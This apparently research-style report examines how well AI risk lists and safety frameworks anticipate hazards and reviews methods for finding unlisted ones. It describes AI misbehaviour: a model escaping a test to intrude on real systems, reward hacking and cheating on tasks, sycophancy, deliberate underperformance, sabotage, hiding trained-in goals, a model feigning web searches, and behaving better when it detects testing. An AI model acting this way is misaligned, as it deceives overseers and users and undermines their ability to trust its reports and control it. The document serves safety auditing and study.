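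Halfway through, the contractors had identified 64 different hazards between them, of which only 22 were on both lists. Excluding hazards from optional features that the customer later dropped, the overlap was 22 of 56. By the end, it was 35 of 46. A different auditor made the second comparison without seeing the first, so some of the increase could reflect a looser standard for what counts as the same hazard. One auditor, for example, had to decide whether "human error" on one list matched three entries about stress, training and manuals on the other.

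The omitted hazards were not especially obscure. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. They disagreed about the severity of 12 of their 35 shared hazards, and in two cases one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences in their designs explained many of these disagreements.

AI risk lists overlap much less. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects them in a database at MIT, and its 2026 version contains 1,725 risk categories from 74 documents. The categories are sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20.

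Some of the 16 kinds of risk missing from the average document may be outside its scope. Some documents deal only with chatbots or robots, and a list of dangerous capabilities has no reason to include unfair hiring. But anyone relying on a single document would usually miss most of the headings. Documents also mention some risks far more often than others. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that in the first version of the database, 63% of documents mentioned unfair discrimination, compared with 12% for competitive dynamics and 2% for the welfare of AI systems.

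The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, from August 2024, had about 770 categories, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The number of categories has since more than doubled, but the number of subdomains has increased only from 23 to 24, and the average document still covers about a third of them. The new subdomain covers risks from interactions among AI systems, which only 7% of the documents mention. Experiments with teams of agents have since shown that this gap in coverage is real.

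The headings may have stayed stable because people had already thought of nearly all the broad kinds of risk by 2024, or because the headings are broad enough to hold almost anything. The evidence fits both explanations. A single subdomain covers cyberattacks, mass harm, and the development and use of weapons, including autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear ones, so a new weapon or hacking technique would not add to the count of 24 subdomains. Most of the tests that developers call dangerous-capability evaluations would also fit under this heading.

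The individual categories are more detailed but very uneven. Many describe the same risk in different words, and some, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", were too vague for Slattery and colleagues to classify. They put about a fifth of the risks they sorted by cause into a group for unclear causes and interactions between humans and AI systems. They add that the source documents rarely explained such interactions. The lists are therefore weakest on interactions, which a list would have to describe in the most detail.

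Uuk and colleagues' *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) takes a similar approach to risks that affect society as a whole. It draws on 86 papers to identify 13 categories of systemic risk, including security, warfare, democracy, the economy and loss of control, and 50 sources of risk that contribute to them. The categories match those in the MIT database fairly well. However, Risto Uuk worked on both projects, and both summarise published research, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had started from scratch.

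*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes the MIT database as a map that does not show, and was never meant to show, how to measure any one risk. Someone still has to turn a listed risk into a threat model and then a test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A hazard can therefore be on a public list for years without appearing in any developer's tests.

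### Six AI cases

Six recent cases give a first impression of how well lists of AI hazards have performed. Each can be classified as listed and expected about when it appeared, listed but mistimed or underrated, or not listed. Four of the cases at least partly concern what models can do, and the other two concern only how models tend to behave.

Hindsight is a problem here. After a chemical accident, the National Academies suggest looking at the safety analyses of similar plants. If those also missed the chain of events, investigators should be wary of blaming the analysts at the plant that had the accident for not seeing it. For AI, the equivalent is to look at what other people wrote before the event.

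#### Finding unknown software flaws

The clearest success is the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which Shevlane and colleagues included in their 2023 list. That year DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, which suggests at least some experts expected the ability soon. According to CSIS, the competing systems later found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

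The speed of progress may still have surprised many people, since the list entry gave no date. But developers had named the capability and built tests for it before it became powerful.

#### The escape from a test

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 combined capability with behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues had listed the skills involved and warned about badly managed tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had discussed the motive under the name "reward hacking", in which systems exploit flaws in how people score them. Nobody appears to have identified the combination as a route to a real intrusion.

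According to a timeline that CSIS cites, there was another warning a few weeks before the incident, when models in training cooperated to cheat on accidentally impossible tasks. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate problem and resumed training, but the behaviour returned within days. As with the valve at the Danish plant, people had seen part of the danger and had not fully dealt with it. The incident is best classed as listed but underrated, although the exact combination was new.

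#### Virology skill

Biological weapons have been on AI risk lists from the start, but most experts in one survey were wrong about when a model would gain a relevant skill. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Most of the experts expected a model to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already matched one.

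The experts were wrong by at least five years about a capability they considered important. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, including this one. A government that accepted their estimates of both timing and risk might have planned to have safeguards ready by 2030, which would have been much too late.

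Forecasters had made a similar mistake about mathematics. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Two examples are too few to show that experts always underestimate AI, but they did in both cases, and underestimating it is the dangerous kind of error.

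In the virology case, the experts listed the right hazard and had a good test for it, but they misjudged when AI models would score highly on that test. The laboratory trial with 153 participants also suggested that a high score does not mean that a novice can make a virus.

#### Attacks on cryptography

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for an American standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find it.

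Whether anyone had listed the ability to break a cryptographic scheme by mathematics depends on how one reads the earlier documents. The 2023 list refers to vulnerabilities in "hardware, software, data". Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 mentions unknown software flaws, complex malware and hard-to-detect network intrusions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 mentions automated attacks on well-defended targets and the discovery of vulnerabilities. None of these passages specifically mentions breaking cryptographic schemes by mathematics.

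A generous reader could include HAWK's weakness under "vulnerabilities". But someone designing a test from these entries would probably have given the model a program or a network to attack, not a mathematical proposal. By that stricter standard, these three documents did not list the capability. Other people may well have, since cryptographers routinely attack each other's schemes and governments invite such attacks when choosing standards. Adding "finds weaknesses in cryptographic schemes" to a list in 2023 would have required no new concept, so this omission is more like the Morse code failure than the damage from CFCs.

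After the discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement* that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. HAWK was not yet in use, so finding its weakness early was also a benefit.

#### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

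Researchers had known about sycophancy for years. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), and OpenAI's own guidelines told its models not to be sycophantic. Yet OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on releases, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard tests and trials with users looked good, and the company released it. OpenAI later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

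This hazard was therefore listed but underrated. It is mild compared with biological weapons, but it is a useful example because the missing test would have been easy to write.

#### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) came across a stranger behaviour in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on the same questions. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it.

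Many lists included misalignment as a harm, and some mentioned bad training data as a cause. But no well-known list included the possibility that training a model narrowly on insecure code could lead it to give hostile answers on a wide range of topics. Researchers found this by accident while studying something else.

There is also unusually good evidence that this was a surprise at the time. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as very surprising, and hindsight could not have affected their ratings because they did not know which results were real.

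| Case | Capability or behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Capability | Listed, and expected about when it came |
| Escape from a test | Both | Listed but underrated; exact combination not listed |
| Virology troubleshooting | Capability | Listed but expected at least five years too late |
| Attacks on cryptography | Capability | Within a broad heading; not specified in three major documents |
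| Sycophancy | Behaviour | Listed but underrated |
| Emergent misalignment | Behaviour | Harm listed; route not listed |

### Cases that the table leaves out

Someone had listed each of the six hazards by the broadest standard, but the documents considered here contained no usable test for two of them. Even if the six were a random sample, two misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 4% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval), a range too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

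They are not a random sample either, because all six attracted attention, and surprising hazards attract more attention than expected ones. A developer that finds a listed danger in testing and quietly fixes it is unlikely to make the news, so the table probably makes lists look worse than they are. The table also omits false alarms, the listed hazards that have not come true, and counting those would make the lists look worse.

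Matching entries to events also involves judgement. Caseley and colleagues reduced this problem by having a second auditor work without knowing the first one's results. A similar check would be fairly easy to arrange for AI. Auditors could take a dated list, agree on which later incidents to include, and match them to entries separately before comparing answers.

Better matching would not help with hazards that nobody has noticed. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had reached the real systems of outside organisations in three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time, and two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions.

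## How hazards are found without a list, and how to estimate what remains

Anthropic knew from OpenAI's incident what to look for when it reviewed its old test runs. Searching for a hazard that nobody has described is harder. The searcher has to decide what to try on the model and then recognise a danger in the results, and existing ideas about danger can limit both steps.

Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting a behaviour in a model and recording the hit rate, which is how often searchers who don't know what the behaviour is find it. In the experiments of 2026, researchers mostly planted tendencies, such as flattering users, so hit rates for hidden capabilities are still largely unknown.

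### People trying things out

In open-ended red teaming, people use a model however they like and report anything worrying. They sometimes notice abilities that nobody had designed a task to measure. For example, people who experimented with a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained as a chat assistant reported that it could sometimes tell who had written a piece of text. Someone could use that ability to unmask an anonymous critic.

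*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier contests in which teams searched for planted behaviours. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, people who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. The second result matters more for dangerous capabilities, because a model that underperforms on purpose is hiding what it can do.

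Contests like these are hard to repeat, because players who know the answer cannot search for the same behaviour again. Researchers have therefore increasingly used AI models to do the searching.

### One model inventing tasks for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one model, the "scientist", probe another, the "subject". The procedure repeats these steps:

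1. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks found so far. At the start these are trivial, such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes code to present and score them.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it seems "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, and the program records what it consistently gets right or wrong.

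With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from exhausted.

This is an impressive variety for a few hundred dollars, but the researchers had not planted any abilities for the search to find, so we can't tell what share it would catch. The search also depends on which tasks the scientist model rates as interesting and can score. Its scores agreed well with people's on most tasks but less well on very difficult ones, which may well be the tasks needed to detect a new dangerous ability.

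### Automated audits

Anthropic's Petri searches for bad behaviour rather than abilities in general. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any tools the scenario needs, and keeps the conversation going for many turns. A judge model scores the transcript on fixed dimensions such as deception. For Petri's first release, Anthropic applied 111 seed instructions to 14 models and elicited behaviours that included deceiving users, undermining oversight and whistleblowing.

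The model's response can be a surprise, but someone has to think of the scenario. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the collection to 181 seeds, advises seed writers to start by brainstorming a wide range of possible behaviours and situations. That is much like writing a list of hazards, although a seed needs to name only the circumstances, not the resulting harm.

A related tool, Bloom, relies on a list even more. A researcher specifies a behaviour, and the tool measures how often and how severely it occurs across many generated scenarios (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Anthropic found that Bloom could distinguish the altered model from the normal one for nine of ten planted quirks. This is a good result for measurement, but Bloom was given the quirk to look for. SURF, a search tool described in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), also starts from a description of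 a type of failure and looks for varied examples of it.

Broad and targeted tools can work together. Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. It includes Bloom, so researchers can follow up a strange finding from a broad audit by measuring how common it is.

#### Hit rates with planted behaviours

The largest test of automated auditing is AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it. The training also taught the models not to confess. An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was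 right.

| What the investigator could use | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Petri's summaries made the investigator slightly worse. Petri's standard seeds focused on opportunities for serious sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involved it. Investigators that read the summaries also asked the model about a third as many questions as those that didn't, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. A list of familiar dangers can therefore make an investigation worse by drawing attention away from an unfamiliar one.

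Results varied widely around the averages. With ordinary chat, the investigator detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one version of the model it detected hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16. Success also depended on the training method, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Repeating an audit would therefore help much less than if every hidden behaviour were equally likely to be found. A more capable investigator might do better, though the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

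In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to Anthropic's real audits. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated audit generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. Its report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. A researcher who also read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

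The judge had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when the system averaged and summarised thousands of them. One of the most useful scores was for "unprompted bizarre behaviour". A category that vague would be almost worthless as a prediction, but it helped the researcher because it could pick up behaviour that no specific category described.

Finding three out of three is encouraging but compatible with a true hit rate as low as 29% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The researcher also knew that the possible hazard was sabotage, so the experiment did not test whether an audit would find a hazard of an unknown kind.

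Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, which could lower the hit rate in a real audit. Petri 2.0 made its scenarios more realistic, and the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested typically fell by 47%. But the changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them.

### Comparing a new model with the old one

A developer that updates a model can look for what has changed instead of examining everything the model does. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this without choosing the differences beforehand:

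1. They group prompts by topic and give the same prompts to both models.
2. For each group, a language model reads some of the paired answers and describes a difference between them.
3. Another language model sees the description and new answers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and scores how well they match it.
4. A statistical test discards descriptions that do not separate the two models reliably.

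The researchers planted 36 personas, one at a time, by giving one of two otherwise identical models an extra instruction. They ran the procedure four times per persona and recovered the persona in all 144 runs. On average, 65% of the topic groups were enough to reveal it, even though the researchers left out the group about the persona itself.

This hit rate is much higher than AuditBench's, but the task was easier because the searchers had an unaltered model for comparison and the instruction affected answers on many subjects. A change that appears only when a user asks about one rare topic will be missed if the prompts don't include that topic. The method then reports nothing, which avoids false alarms but could wrongly reassure a developer.

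Researchers can also compare the internal features of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a program that learns a shared dictionary of those features and reserves part of it for features found in only one model. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. On artificial data with 102 planted differences, their version found more of the differences than earlier versions did but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a danger is worse than making an unnecessary check.

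They also suggest that a comparison like this could have caught the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, though nobody has tested this. Catching it may not require looking inside the model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that having a language model compare the two models' answers worked about as well as one of the methods that examine internal features.

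Looking for differences between an old model and a new one will miss any dangerous ability that both have and nobody noticed in the old one.

### Learning from real use

Users try things that testers do not think of, and *Chunky Post-Training* notes that developers typically see the full range of failures only after release. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an early tool for studying what users do. A model summarises conversations without private details, the system groups similar summaries, and analysts look at the groups instead of individual conversations. An unexpected group can reveal a use that nobody had listed, but only after it has happened.

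OpenAI has tried to get some of the same information before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write it instead. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the answers. Nobody has to invent the situations, and the model is much less likely to detect that it is being tested. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

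The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They knew of only one significant new misbehaviour in that period, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Their audit would have found this behaviour before release. A single case is weak evidence that the audit can find new misbehaviours, especially since this one was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

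They also forecast how common known misbehaviours would be after release. The forecasts tracked the real rates closely overall, with a correlation of 0.91, but some were far off. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The forecasts for that model were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same, though they did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

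Old conversations contain the requests people made of an older and usually weaker model, so they may not test abilities that only the new model has. Rare failures are also hard to find this way. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, and the automated audit would still have to recognise it.

### The chance that the next finding is new

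With any method, people can get a rough idea of how much they have missed from how often their findings repeat. If they keep finding the same few problems, they have probably seen most of what their search can find, but if almost every finding is of a new kind, many more probably remain.

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to calculate this in 1953. It came from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The missing mass is the probability that the next finding will be of a kind not yet seen. If $n$ is the number of findings and $f_1$ the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

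$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why this works, imagine that each finding in turn had arrived last. It would have been new only if its kind appears exactly once in the record. The share of findings that would have been new is therefore $f_1/n$, and the next finding should have about the same chance of being new.

Suppose testers record 400 findings of 60 kinds, and 24 of those kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 24/400, or 6%.

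The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of the number of unseen kinds in 1984, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) lists among the classical tools for this problem. If $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, the number of unseen kinds, $f_0$, is at least about

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{24^2}{2 \times 12} = 24$$

The reasoning is short. Suppose that kind $i$ turns up $\lambda_i$ times on average in a search of this size, and that the actual number of times follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. The expected values are then

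$$f_0 = \sum e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad f_1 = \sum \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad 2f_2 = \sum \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $f_1^2 \le f_0 \times 2f_2$. Chao's figure is a minimum because there could be any number of extremely rare kinds that hardly affect $f_1$ or $f_2$.

The testers have therefore found at most about 71% of the kinds (60 of 84), even though the kinds they missed account for only about 6% of findings. The 6% is a share of findings, so if one conversation in 1,000 produces a finding, about 60 conversations in a million would involve a kind the testers have not seen.

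With only 400 findings, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 400 findings and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 26 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 32%. The actual error is typically less than five points, but an error of five points would be almost as large as the estimate itself. Guaranteeing an error of no more than one point would take about 257,000 findings.

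#### Use in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each input belongs to one or more "species", such as the path it takes through the code. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species.

This estimate is useful even if the software has never failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that it is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes an error, since the first error would be a new species. If 50 species have each appeared only once in a million inputs, the estimated chance of an error is at most 1 in 20,000.

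AI developers could do something similar by counting every kind of behaviour, including harmless ones, instead of waiting for failures. They would have to define the kinds so that a dangerous behaviour counts as new. If "copies files" is one kind, and an agent has often copied files to make backups, then copying files to steal them would not count as new.

#### Deciding when to stop testing

A developer that checks its estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure after every test, and stops once the estimate looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper limit on that chance that stays valid whenever the developer stops. The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance is below some threshold, losing money when a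 new kind of failure appears and gaining a little when none does. The developer accepts the threshold only after the gambler has become rich, which is unlikely to happen if the true chance is above the threshold.

They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance that a session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15%. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. Checking every session for failures is expensive, so they also tested a version that relied partly on a cheap automated judge. That version needed only 896 reliable labels, but the developer had to run 8,943 sessions.

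A 10% chance per session of a new kind of failure would be far too high if the failure were dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to run about 30,000 sessions, even if none of them produced a new kind of failure.

### When the estimate fails

These estimates rest on assumptions that safety testing often violates, and some violations make a search look much more complete than it is.

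#### Random sampling

Good-Turing estimates only how likely the next finding from the same search is to be of a new kind. A team that ran Petri's 181 seeds over and over would eventually see, at least twice, every kind of failure those seeds can produce. No kind would then have appeared only once, so the estimate would be 0%, even if a 182nd seed could reveal a new kind of failure.

A search can also make the estimate too high. At the end of Lu and colleagues' experiment, 20% of proposals were new, partly because the scientist was trying to be original. The share of ordinary requests that would involve an undiscovered ability may be lower.

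Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a known mismatch between testing and real use. If coding tasks are five times as common in testing as in real use, they count a new failure on a coding task as one fifth of a failure. But this requires knowing how common each type of task will be in real use, and they cannot correct for tasks that never appear in testing. Attackers are a further problem because they deliberately look for requests that ordinary users would almost never make.

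#### A model that stays the same

The 400 findings must all come from the same system. If a developer fixes problems during testing, adds new tools, or combines findings from three versions of a model, the record no longer describes the version to be released.

#### Agreed kinds

The result depends on what counts as one kind. Suppose that 10 of the 24 kinds seen once are variants of common problems. Merging them with those problems reduces the missing mass from 6% to 3.5% and Chao's estimate from 24 unseen kinds to about eight. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same effect when software treats paraphrases as different items. If testers instead count every failure as its own kind, the estimated chance that the next one is new stays at 100% however many failures they find.

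*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such estimates for AI models can depend on which answers count. The researchers repeatedly asked nine models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases, removed invalid answers, and used a smoothed version of Good-Turing to estimate how many more each model would name if asked 100 times as often. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189. When the researchers also accepted related items such as lemmas and formulas, its count rose to 974 and the estimated total roughly doubled to 2,410.

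Some of the estimates contradict each other. Mistral's model was estimated to contain knowledge of 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases altogether. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the estimates were also higher for theorems than for mathematical items of all kinds. Extrapolating this far is unreliable even for theorems and diseases, which are defined in reference works, and AI hazards have no comparable reference works.

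Small samples also cause problems. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) examines cases in which researchers have only a few answers from a language model and do not know how many different meanings are possible. In its example, Chao's method overestimated how many new meanings a limited further sample would contain, partly because the method estimates the total number instead.

#### Rare hazards that do the most damage

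Like unweighted coverage, the missing mass ignores severity. If each unseen kind in the example did 1,000 times as much damage per occurrence as a known one, the unseen kinds would account for

$$\frac{0.06 \times 1000}{0.06 \times 1000 + 0.94} \approx 98\%$$

of the expected damage. This could happen in practice, because developers try hardest to remove the serious failures they see often, so the serious ones that remain may be rare. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

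### Forecasting rare cases of a known behaviour

Testers can better predict a rare behaviour if they already know what it is. A model that refuses a request once may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer if asked again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each request in a small test, then uses the riskiest requests to predict how likely harmful answers are across many more requests.

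If $Q(n)$ is the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in $n$ reaches, they find that for large $n$ it approximately follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The logarithm (to base 10) has gone from −3 to −2, so its size has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase.

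| Number of requests | Chance for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these results concern the chance that a model produces one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate. A smaller, more realistic test counted any answer containing a key term. In that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

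The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, whereas popular models receive billions. The researchers also assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test, but attackers who learn from their failures would change their requests. Above all, someone must define the harmful answer before measuring its probability. OpenAI could have used the method to estimate how often calculator hacking would occur among a million users, but only after somebody had noticed it once.

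## What safety tests and rules cover, and what a passed test shows

A developer can set aside part of its testing for hazards that nobody has named, but hardly any developer promises to. Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which explain which catastrophic risks the companies look for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

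Nine of the twelve frameworks cover only two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Every company scored between 0% and 10% for having a process to find other kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mentioned that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a search for them or committed to revising its threat models based on what its red teams find.

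Scores were generally low, with a median of 18% and Anthropic scoring highest at 34%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, but it would score no more than 10% on finding unknown kinds of risk, because no company has made a good commitment in that area.

These scores measure written commitments, and companies can do more or less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues did not count work that companies describe only in other documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI both run open-ended searches. But xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The study is therefore strong evidence that companies do not promise to look for unknown hazards, but weaker evidence that they fail to do so in practice. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also helped write G42's framework, which ranked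 third.

### How the frameworks have changed

Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for four dangers:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
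- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily
- automating research, with AI research as the current focus

Anthropic studies cyberattacks closely, as its attack on HAWK shows, but none of these thresholds covers them. The company deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

Anthropic has also moved away from fixed tests. In October 2024, it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, partly because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". Since February 2026, it has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its criteria for choosing which threat models to assess. Outsiders can then point out omissions, but a company can give good reasons for the risks it chose without having searched for others. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the reports valuable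 but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now allows the release of more dangerous models if the safeguards are good enough. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, which was in the first version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

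Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that, of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind covered all four of the usual kinds of risk.

### Five conditions for tracking a hazard

OpenAI is unusual in publishing its conditions for putting a capability on its main list. The capability's risk has to meet all five conditions, and each can exclude a different kind of hazard.

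| Condition | What it requires | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Harm by an unknown mechanism, as with CFCs |
| Measurable | Testers have, or can build, a test that closely tracks the potential for harm | Manipulation of public opinion |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack that kills 100 people |
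| Net new | People could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | A danger that was already as easy to bring about |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or cannot prevent it once it is under way | Slow damage that people could still reverse |

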